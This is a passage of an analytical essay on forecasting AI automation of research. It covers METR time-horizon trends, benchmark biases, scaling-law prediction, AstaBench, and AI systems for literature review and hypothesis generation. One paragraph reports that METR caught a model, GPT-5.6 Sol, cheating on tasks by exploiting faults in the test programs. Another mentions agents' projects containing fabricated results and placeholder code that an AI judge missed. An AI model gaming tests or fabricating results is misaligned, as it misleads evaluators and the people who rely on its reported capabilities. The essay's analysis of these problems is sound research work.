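Even an 80% success rate is low for some research work. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### When the slope changes

All these dates assume that the trend continues at a steady rate. If it speeds up, a forecast based on the older trend will give dates that are too late. This happened to Cotra, a forecaster now at METR. Progress was so fast that in March 2026 she called her January guess for the end of the year much too conservative.

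If the trend slows, a forecast based on recent years will give dates that are too early. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons are growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the expected slowdown to limits on scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase this training very rapidly while it was a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. The argument is plausible, but the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

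Past data can't show whether growth will speed up, stay steady or level off. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. For a one-month horizon at 50% success, steady growth gave an average date of September 2028, 10 months later than the faster accelerating curve, which gave November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, the gap was 31 months. The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon. (These dates differ from those in the table above because they depend on the models available at the time and on the number of hours counted as a month.) Extrapolating over two or three doublings is therefore much safer than extrapolating over ten.

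### When the tests run out

A test that has become too easy can distort a forecast in either direction. On an ordinary benchmark, a score of 98% leaves little room for improvement, so later models score barely higher even if they are much more capable. The measured trend flattens, and the forecast predicts too late a date. Epoch AI limits this problem by adding harder benchmarks, and it only includes a model in its index if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%.

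For time horizons, the error more often makes the best models look too good. If METR overestimates the length of some tasks and underestimates others, the tasks listed as longest will include a disproportionate number of overestimates. A model that completes a 10-hour task mistakenly listed as 25 hours gets credit for 25 hours. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Using a different curve could lower them by up to 35%.

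At least one error goes in the other direction. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, who would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for these attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

These corrections change the forecast much less than a change in the trend's slope would. Cutting a horizon by 30% removes about half a doubling, which makes the forecast date about two months later on the faster trend. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's variations of the analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the slope, but the public data aren't detailed enough to test this.

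Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem when they used the AIs' own results to estimate each task's difficulty and compared this with its length. For most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose at all. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks is also a tenfold increase in length, but it requires a much larger gain in ability.

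Anthropic's best horizon went from 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, which is 4.5 doublings, and then to 12 hours in another year, which is three. The first year may have had more doublings because it included most of the easy stretch, not because progress has since slowed. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, between a week and a month. A flat one would make the forecast of May 2027 too late, and a steep one would make it too early.

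### When developers train for the test

If developers train models on the kinds of task that a test contains, scores rise faster than general capability and the forecast comes out too early. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a handful of long tasks can change the horizon estimate a great deal. For example, five machine-learning problems in METR's set are public, and leaving them out lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, leaving them out changes the horizon by only 5% to 10%. One of the five problems involves training a small chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 never solved it, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate because the model is good at optimisation problems generally.

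Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent a company from training on thousands of similar ones. Checking one benchmark against another doesn't help much either. A critic quoted by the newsletter Transformer argues that the leading companies tune their models for all the well-known tests, so the tests can all be wrong in the same direction. The ECI would share that error, because averaging 41 scores removes only the errors that differ between them.

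A model can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the test program. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated the same way. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as successes overstates the model's capability, but counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

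The best check on these estimates is to measure AI on work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish time horizons based on their own staff's use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these with the horizons expected from the same models' ECI scores and METR's trend. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months on the faster trend.

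A forecaster could add 20 months if that gap stayed constant, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implies, which would make the delay longer every month. Four months is a short period, and the comparison relies on Naam's conversion from index points to hours. Some of the tasks staff gave the AI may also have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. Even if these problems account for most of the gap, the May 2027 date applies to well-specified tasks with automatic marking, and a laboratory should expect to wait longer for the same performance on its own work.

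## Predicting one research task from a general score

A laboratory head who expects AI to finish month-long tasks in 2027 still doesn't know whether it will monitor training runs, choose experiments or both. Predicting that requires a list of research tasks and evidence of how closely AI's performance on each follows its general score.

### The list of tasks

Epoch AI drew up its list of over sixty AI R&D tasks from published studies and its own brainstorming. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has its own inputs and outputs. Run work, for example, might start with a benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. Run has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping public-facing models stable. Each subcategory contains individual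 tasks rated from 0 to 5.

Epoch AI divided a task further whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times. It also used smaller tasks where the work requires research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people seem to disagree about such tasks. Smaller tasks make disagreements easier to locate, but dividing tasks also changes the share that counts as automated. Suppose AI has fully automated 30 of 60 tasks, or 50%. Dividing five of the remaining tasks into three each would lengthen the list to 70 and lower the automated share to 43%, without any change in what AI can do. Predicting the ratings of named tasks is therefore safer than predicting the automated share of the list.

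The list describes how people do research, and AI may do it differently. Epoch AI's example is a memo that summarises the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways of communicating with each other. That task could stay at 0 permanently without slowing research down. AI may also introduce tasks that nobody does today. Epoch AI concedes that if AI makes progress in a way that looks nothing like human research, the list would miss it completely.

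Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, used his eight interviews to sort tasks by how easily AI could take them over. He judged writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs to be easier to automate, and choosing research directions and interpreting results to be harder. He left a few tasks open, such as organising a training run across many machines. The interviewees suggested ways to test AI on most of these tasks, but nobody proposed a concrete test for organising such a run, although two stressed its importance. Opinions like these suggest the order in which tasks will be automated, but they don't show how much better AI will get at a task when its general score rises by ten points.

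### From a general score to a benchmark

A forecaster can estimate that from the records of past models:

1. Choose the benchmark that most resembles the task.
2. Collect past models' results on it, along with their general scores. Leave the chosen benchmark out of the general score, because otherwise the forecast partly predicts itself.
3. Fit a curve that relates the two.
4. Use the curve to predict the next model's result before anyone tests it.
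5. Compare the prediction with the result and keep a record of the error.

The method comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or to the computing power used to train it. Researchers had usually fitted such laws to three to five models from a single family, because models from different developers reach different levels of skill with the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues fitted theirs to 77 public models from 21 families, using the models' results on standard benchmarks in place of computing power.

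They reduced those results to a few numbers with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted average of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, then a second average that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component alone accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and the first three for about 97%. The first is close to an overall average. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. The predicted score p on a new benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, then follows from

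log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components, and α and the βs are numbers estimated for that benchmark. This gives the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with three kinds of capability in place of one. If β₁ is large and the other two are near zero, the benchmark follows general capability closely.

Ruan and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to weak models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. It worked on several tasks that other researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling the letters of a word, because models seemed to gain the ability suddenly at a certain size. Results from dozens of models instead of five showed a steep but smooth curve rather than a sudden jump. The formula also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of models that scored more than 10 points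 lower. Programming skill was weighted heavily in those predictions. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published predictions for models that didn't yet exist. By September they had checked these against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open models, and the predictions matched the results well.

For agents, though, Ruan and colleagues predicted only the overall score on each collection of tasks. That is easier than predicting the score on one task, because the errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Owen had earlier used computing power to predict results on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks, and succeeded for the collection as a whole but not for individual tasks.

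*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of the method on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each version to earlier models and predicting later ones. Predicting a benchmark score directly from a model's release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the best models. Using the date to predict a general score, and that score to predict the benchmark score, reduced the error by about a third, to 8.2 points, at least over short periods. Some of the test periods lasted only two months.

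Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three benchmarks of agent work. For SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software, they predicted a score of 54% by January 2026 with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools and decides what happens when an attempt fails. When they wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Something similar happened with *CORE-Bench Hard*, a test of reproducing published results. Its maintainers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better with a different scaffold and they had corrected some grading errors. Because performance on a task depends on the scaffold as well as the model, a forecast has to specify both.

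Their third benchmark, RE-Bench, is the closest to AI research, and the forecast for it was the least certain. They had results for only eight models. They estimated that agents would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### How much one general factor explains

The method works best if a single general factor explains most of the differences in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explains 75% of these differences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews work by Ilić and Gignac, who put the figure at about 66%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the corresponding figure is usually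 40 to 60%.

If a general score explains 75% of the variance in a benchmark, the typical prediction error is still half the original spread, because variance is measured in squared differences and √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Suppose models' scores on the benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points. Predictions based on a model's exact general score will have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and will miss by more than that about a third of the time. If the general score explains 90% of the variance, the standard deviation of the errors falls to about 6 points.

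These studies also make the general factor look stronger than it is for forecasting. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models good at everything, which makes any two benchmarks appear closely related. Forecasting the next leading model requires knowing how benchmarks are related among strong recent models, so Krakauer divided the models by period. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from just four models, too few to establish a decline. The analysis is worth repeating with the many models released since.

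METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons across kinds of work. Those for science questions, mathematics contests and software all lay between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months, which is between fourfold and 64-fold growth in a year. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon on one research task is a hundredth of its horizon in software, and both double every four months, the research task is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years. The general trend may then predict the right direction for both tasks but the wrong date for one of them.

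All these comparisons use work that somebody could turn into a test. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered much more ordinary work. It tested whether AI improves at many tasks together, like a rising tide, or goes quickly from failure to success on one narrow group of tasks after another, like crashing waves. In the study, 41 models attempted realistic examples of 6,648 tasks from the O*NET database. People with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings. An attempt counted as a success if a manager would accept the result without edits.

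They found a rising tide, in which newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success also fell slowly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length divided the odds of success by 1.3, which reduces a 60% chance to 53%. On METR's curve, with the slope of 0.6 that matches Claude Opus 4.6's horizons, the same increase divides the odds by four, which reduces a 60% chance to 27%.

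Because the curve is flatter, a small rise in success rate corresponds to a large increase in the length of task that models can do. Success rates in the study rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, but the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. A forecaster who looks only at the doubling time could easily expect a workplace to change suddenly, when the people in it would notice a gradual change.

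This is the best evidence that a rise in general capability reaches most desk work, including work that nobody has made into a benchmark. But the choice of tasks contributed to the result. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, so the study can't show whether progress also reaches work where AI was no help to begin with. Success rates also differed between kinds of work, at 50% for legal tasks and 69% for the desk work of installation, maintenance and repair. Success fell measurably with the length of the task in only about half of the job families. They conclude that the relationship between length and success does not carry over from one kind of work to another. A forecaster therefore has to estimate it separately for research.

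### Four parts of research on the same models

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on several parts of research, so we can try the procedure with real scores. AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has over 2,400 problems from 11 benchmarks in four categories: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and end-to-end discovery, in which an agent takes a research idea to a written report. Bragg and colleagues ran nine models with the same simple scaffold, ReAct. Keeping the scaffold fixed matters because it can affect scores. GPT-5 scored 55% in the code category with ReAct and 31% with another general-purpose scaffold.

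The calculation below predicts a model's score in one category from its average in the other three, which serves as the general score. A straight line fitted to the seven models older than GPT-5 gives predictions for GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5-mini. The last two columns show the average error, in points, when each of the nine models is left out in turn and predicted from the other eight. One column is for predictions that use the general score, and the other is for predictions that simply take the average of the other eight models.

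| Category | GPT-5: predicted / actual | GPT-5-mini: predicted / actual | Average error with the general score | Average error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature understanding | 50 / 55 | 43 / 37 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| Code and execution | 49 / 55 | 31 / 51 | 8.5 | 16.4 |
| Data analysis | 34 / 31 | 23 / 27 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| End-to-end discovery | 36 / 36 | 26 / 13 | 9.4 | 15.3 |

The predictions are good for GPT-5, with no error much above 6 points, but poor for GPT-5-mini, which scored 20 points higher than predicted on code and 13 points lower on end-to-end discovery. A laboratory that chose GPT-5-mini for its coding skill could be badly disappointed by its performance on a whole project.

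The general score predicts literature understanding best. It halves the error there and in the code category, but removes only about a third of it in data analysis. The largest errors are in end-to-end discovery, and the perfect prediction for GPT-5 was partly luck. When Claude Sonnet 4 is left out of the fit, the line predicts a score of 20% in that category, but the model scored 46%. There are only nine models, and some of the error is noise in the scores, which have margins of up to 8 points either way. A straight line is also a crude choice for end-to-end discovery, where the four weakest models all scored below 5%.

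Scores on single benchmarks are harder to predict than category averages. In the code category, GPT-5 averaged 6 points higher than o3, an older OpenAI model. It scored 25 points higher on SUPER-Expert, which tests whether an agent can set up and run machine-learning experiments from published code. On a benchmark of reproducing published results, it scored 11 points lower, though that difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI's tasks are about as narrow as these benchmarks or narrower, so forecasts for them should have wider margins than the table suggests.

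Among newer models, end-to-end discovery differs even more from the other categories. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on literature, code and data analysis, but Claude Opus 4.7 was 5.1 points ahead overall. Since the overall score is the average of the four categories, its lead in end-to-end discovery must have been more than 20 points. Predicting that category from the other three would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Ai2 cautions that a Claude model also grades the end-to-end projects. Bias toward its own family's style might explain part of the gap, though a 20-point bias would be large.

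### Tasks that are hard to grade

The procedure needs a benchmark, and people build benchmarks for tasks where they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Pimpale and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks with easily verified solutions. Terminal-Bench's science edition needed tasks that were interesting to scientists, hard for leading agents and specified well enough to grade, which its makers describe as difficult to write. The first version had 376 contributors and 70 tasks, and the best agent solved 30% of the tasks. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for judging whether a laboratory should abandon a line of work.

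Gradable tasks are also the easiest to train on. Ai2 reports that General Reasoning, a company that builds infrastructure for reinforcement learning, has already turned SUPER-Expert, one of AstaBench's tasks, into a training environment for models.

An example with invented numbers shows how this biases a forecast. Suppose general capability rises by 10 index points, which raises scores on every research task by 10 percentage points. Developers also train on the tasks that are easy to grade, which raises those scores by another 10 points. The forecaster sees only the graded tasks, finds a gain of 20 points and concludes that each index point adds two percentage points. That rate predicts twice the actual gain in choosing research questions, which nobody can grade or train on. More benchmarks of gradable tasks wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias. The link between general capability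 and research tasks is therefore least tested where research is hardest to grade.

The errors recorded in the last step of the procedure can help detect whether training on the test is raising scores. If it is, new models should land above the curve on old, public benchmarks and closer to it on ones that developers have never seen. SUPER-Expert can be used to check for this because it has become a training environment. If models released since then improve more on it than on AstaBench's other code benchmarks, practice is a likely cause. A jump in one model's score would be weak evidence, since GPT-5 gained 25 points over o3 before Ai2 reported that the benchmark was being used for training.

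Paying experts to grade the work is a more direct check. A laboratory could give each new model the same dozen hard-to-grade tasks, such as interpreting an ambiguous result or planning the next three experiments, and have its scientists rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the ratings rise more slowly than the curve from gradable tasks predicts, the gap measures the bias, and the forecaster can correct for it. Mertens and colleagues' ratings show that people can judge open-ended work on a large scale, though this costs far more than grading with a test program.

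AI judges are cheaper but can overlook serious flaws. AstaBench uses them to grade end-to-end discovery, and when Ai2 had to replace the judge in 2026, the new one was notably stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code. The earlier scores had been too high in the category that is hardest to grade. Ai2 rescored the old results, which is necessary for fitting a single curve to the old and new scores.

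A forecaster can run a wider check by dividing the tasks on Epoch AI's list into those that have a good benchmark and those that have none, then asking AI researchers to rate both groups every six months. The raters shouldn't see the benchmark results, which might influence their ratings. If the general index keeps rising but ratings rise only for the tasks with benchmarks, the index no longer predicts the automation of other research tasks.

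## Testing the forecast on literature review and hypothesis generation

Readers can check much of a literature review against the papers it cites, for example by confirming that a paper reports a certain number, but they can't check a hypothesis until it has been tested. If AI improves first at tasks that are easy to check, it should have become good at reviewing literature before it became good at proposing hypotheses.

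### Four tasks in a literature review

The biologist who studies heat-sensitive yeast has to find potentially relevant papers, screen out those about other genes, extract facts such as the temperature and the share of cells that survived, and synthesise the results into an account of what is known. Medical researchers often do this work as a systematic review, in which they set the search terms and the criteria for excluding papers in advance so that others can repeat it.

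AI could already match experts at some kinds of synthesis in 2024. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that retrieves passages from a large store of papers and uses a language model to write an answer from them. Experts compared its answers with 108 written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers in 70% of comparisons when it ran on GPT-4o, and in 51% when it ran on a much smaller model. The 51% is effectively a tie, because with 108 comparisons, chance alone could shift the share by about nine points either way.

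Without the OpenScholar retrieval system, GPT-4o often cited papers inaccurately or cited papers that don't exist. Adding OpenScholar made its answers 12% more correct. Retrieval makes invented references less likely, but a model can still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't support. This error is harder to catch than an invented reference because somebody has to read the paper. If 2% of citations are unsupported, a review with 150 references contains about three bad ones, and the biologist must check all 150 to find them or accept the risk.

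*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) gives an example of AI finding papers. Robin is a system for biological research built at the research organisation FutureHouse, and its two search agents are based on PaperQA2, FutureHouse's earlier literature system. When asked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin reviewed 151 papers on the disease and then about 400 on one possible mechanism and on existing treatments. A person would need about 180 hours to read them all at 20 minutes a paper. A single paper among them showed that a compound called Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells clear away debris, and this compound became Robin's first promising candidate.

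A search can find one useful paper and still miss many other relevant ones. To measure how many it missed, somebody has to compile a list of relevant papers independently and count how many the system finds. Screening requires the same check. Suppose a search returns 2,000 papers, of which 40 are relevant. A system that keeps 95% of the relevant papers and wrongly keeps 5% of the others leaves 136 papers to read, 38 of them relevant. This saves a lot of work, but if one of the two discarded relevant papers contains the only contrary result, the review may reach the wrong conclusion.

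Better models won't fix every gap in a literature search. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that proposes hypotheses. They warn that it relies on open-access papers, so it may miss earlier work behind paywalls, and that it has access to few negative results.

Extracting data from papers often involves a decision. Ghareeb and colleagues needed a concentration for each drug they tested, and chose the highest when papers gave several, as they sometimes did. Another laboratory could reasonably have chosen the most common one, so an AI that extracts such numbers needs a rule for these cases or a person to ask.

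Whether AI has automated literature review therefore depends on what the review is for. Robin takes the name of a disease and produces a ranked list of drugs without anyone reading the papers. A mistake there wastes one test, so this kind of review is at or near level 5 on Epoch AI's scale. In a systematic review that guides the treatment of patients, people still have good reason to check which papers the AI excluded and which numbers it extracted, so screening and extraction are assisted tasks, even if the AI does most of both.

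### How Co-Scientist produces and ranks ideas

Google's Co-Scientist consists of several agents that all run on the same family of models, Gemini 2.0 in the published tests, with different instructions. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent assigns the work:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and stages debates between imaginary scientists to produce the first hypotheses.
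2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a journal's referee would, looking for errors and for earlier work.
3. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, usually by simulating a debate about which is better.
5. An evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses, for example by combining two of them or simplifying one.
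6. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and passes them to the other agents for the next round.

The agents repeat these steps until the supervisor stops them. Search helps them criticize ideas as well as generate them. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the reflection agent search tools, the system stopped inventing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula for A's chance of winning is

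expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each comparison, a hypothesis's rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change. With K at 32, if two hypotheses both start at 1200, the winner moves to 1216 and the loser to 1184. A hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time, so it gains only about 8 points when it wins.

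Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses kept rising the longer it ran. But the ratings come from a language model that compares hypotheses and picks the winners, so the rise shows only that the model picks later hypotheses more often. Gottweis and colleagues stress that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5.

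Robin also uses a language model as its judge. For thirty drugs, the judge compares 300 randomly chosen pairs out of a possible 435. Ghareeb and colleagues based the judge's instructions on comparisons made by experts, and on average 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance. The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When given the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, while the experts did so 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

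This agreement shows that the judge can predict which ideas experts like, but experts may like the wrong ideas. An AI judge may also weigh ideas differently than experts do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. Developers still use such judges because they have nothing better. *CytoCoScientist* (November 2026), for example, ranks its hypotheses in a similar tournament because there is no direct empirical measure for untested hypotheses.

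### What worked in the laboratory

*Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia. Both teams had tested some of their system's ideas in a laboratory. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes this as rare. Most developers stop once a judge has called an idea novel.

Gottweis and colleagues focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and on fibrosis (scarring) of the liver. In the table, a single drug counts as working if it reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. A combination counts as working if the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. A fibrosis target counts as working if a drug aimed at it reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

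| What Co-Scientist proposed | How people chose what to test | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs to reuse against leukaemia | Oncologists picked from the 30 top-ranked drugs | 5 | 3 worked, 2 failed |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against leukaemia | Experts picked three leading candidates | 3 | 1 worked, 2 failed |
| Drug combinations against leukaemia | The team tested seven of the system's proposals | 7 | 2 worked in both types of cell tested, 4 in one type, 1 in neither |
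| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Experts picked three top-ranked targets | 3 | 2 worked, 1 failed |

The three successful drugs in the first row already had some evidence supporting them. One, binimetinib, had been trialled in patients with advanced leukaemia, with limited success, and Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease. The second row is a better test of new ideas, but it has only three cases, and one success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

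The one new drug that worked, KIRA6, also has mixed results. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for the non-leukaemia control cells. But halving the growth of two other types of leukaemia cell took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to stop those would harm the control cells first.

Experts chose all the single drugs from high-ranking candidates, so the success rates reflect both the system's and the experts' selection. Without tests of low-ranked drugs, we can't tell whether the ranking helped.

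Gottweis and colleagues also report a test on an unpublished discovery. A group of microbiologists had worked out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread among many species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was correct: these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses to enter different bacteria. One question isn't enough to show how often the system would succeed, and the microbiologists knew beforehand that this one had an answer worth finding.

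The Robin team tested the five candidates the judge ranked highest, and then ten more that Robin proposed after seeing the first results. They measured how well each drug made retinal cells clear debris. Y-27632 stood out in the first round, and ripasudil, a related drug that Japan has approved for glaucoma, did even better in the second. Ghareeb and colleagues do not report how many of the 15 failed.

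Robin's data-analysis agent calculated that the drug ripasudil increased debris clearance 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the experiment got 1.75-fold. Both found an improvement, but a laboratory deciding whether to spend money on the drug would want to know which figure is right.

The published paper makes more modest claims than the preprint. The preprint's abstract described ripasudil as part of "a novel treatment" and Robin as automating the key intellectual steps of science. The *Nature* abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates" and to the automation of hypothesis generation and data analysis. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, an announcement on Edison Scientific's site, also reports tests in human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on cells' daily rhythm.

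Scientists had already suggested drugs of ripasudil's type for the wet form of the disease, and the paper on Y-27632 had shown that such a drug helps retinal cells. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect. Robin's developers agreed that it was not yet a "move 37", a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. But connecting known facts is still useful, since a drug's second use often goes unnoticed for years. Nobody yet knows whether ripasudil helps patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that we should ask what level of claim the validation of such work supports. Success in cultured cells supports further testing of the drug but doesn't show that it treats the disease.

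### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

The tests above involved a few ideas that people had already selected. Two studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford compared larger numbers of AI and human ideas in research on language models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the first study's AI system, which retrieved papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who didn't know where each idea came from rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those written by human researchers.

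Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then randomly assigned 43 researchers one of these ideas each to carry out. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers could change details such as the choice of data but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

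| | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is the firmest result of the study. The evidence that the human ideas were better in the end is weaker. If every review counts as a separate piece of evidence, the human ideas did significantly better on everything except novelty. But four or five reviewers read each paper, and their opinions of one weak project are little evidence about AI ideas in general. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final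 differences was significant.

The researchers might also have put less effort into the AI ideas, on which they spent an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the human ones. That probably doesn't explain the fall, because reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea. Si and colleagues think the difference arose because reviewers who saw only the written ideas had to guess whether a method would work. Once reviewers had results, they judged the ideas on the evidence and noticed weaknesses that had been missed.

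The scores ideas received on paper also predicted their later scores poorly, and AI ideas rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting later. This is a problem for any system that ranks untested ideas, especially if it learns to rank them as experts would. Robin's judge picks the drugs that experts would pick, so it may make the same errors. Si and colleagues suggest using experimental results to guide the search for ideas, as Robin did when it used its first five tests to choose the next ten drugs.

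The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 39 points behind the leading models of October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it can't show how good AI ideas are now. Today's models may be better at anticipating which ideas will fail, or they may only be better at making ideas persuasive on paper. Somebody would have to repeat the experiment with a current model to find out which.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

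Even a correct idea can be hard to credit to AI. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing technique, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA for similar oddities. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One of the 20 was an array of repeats beside a known type of enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

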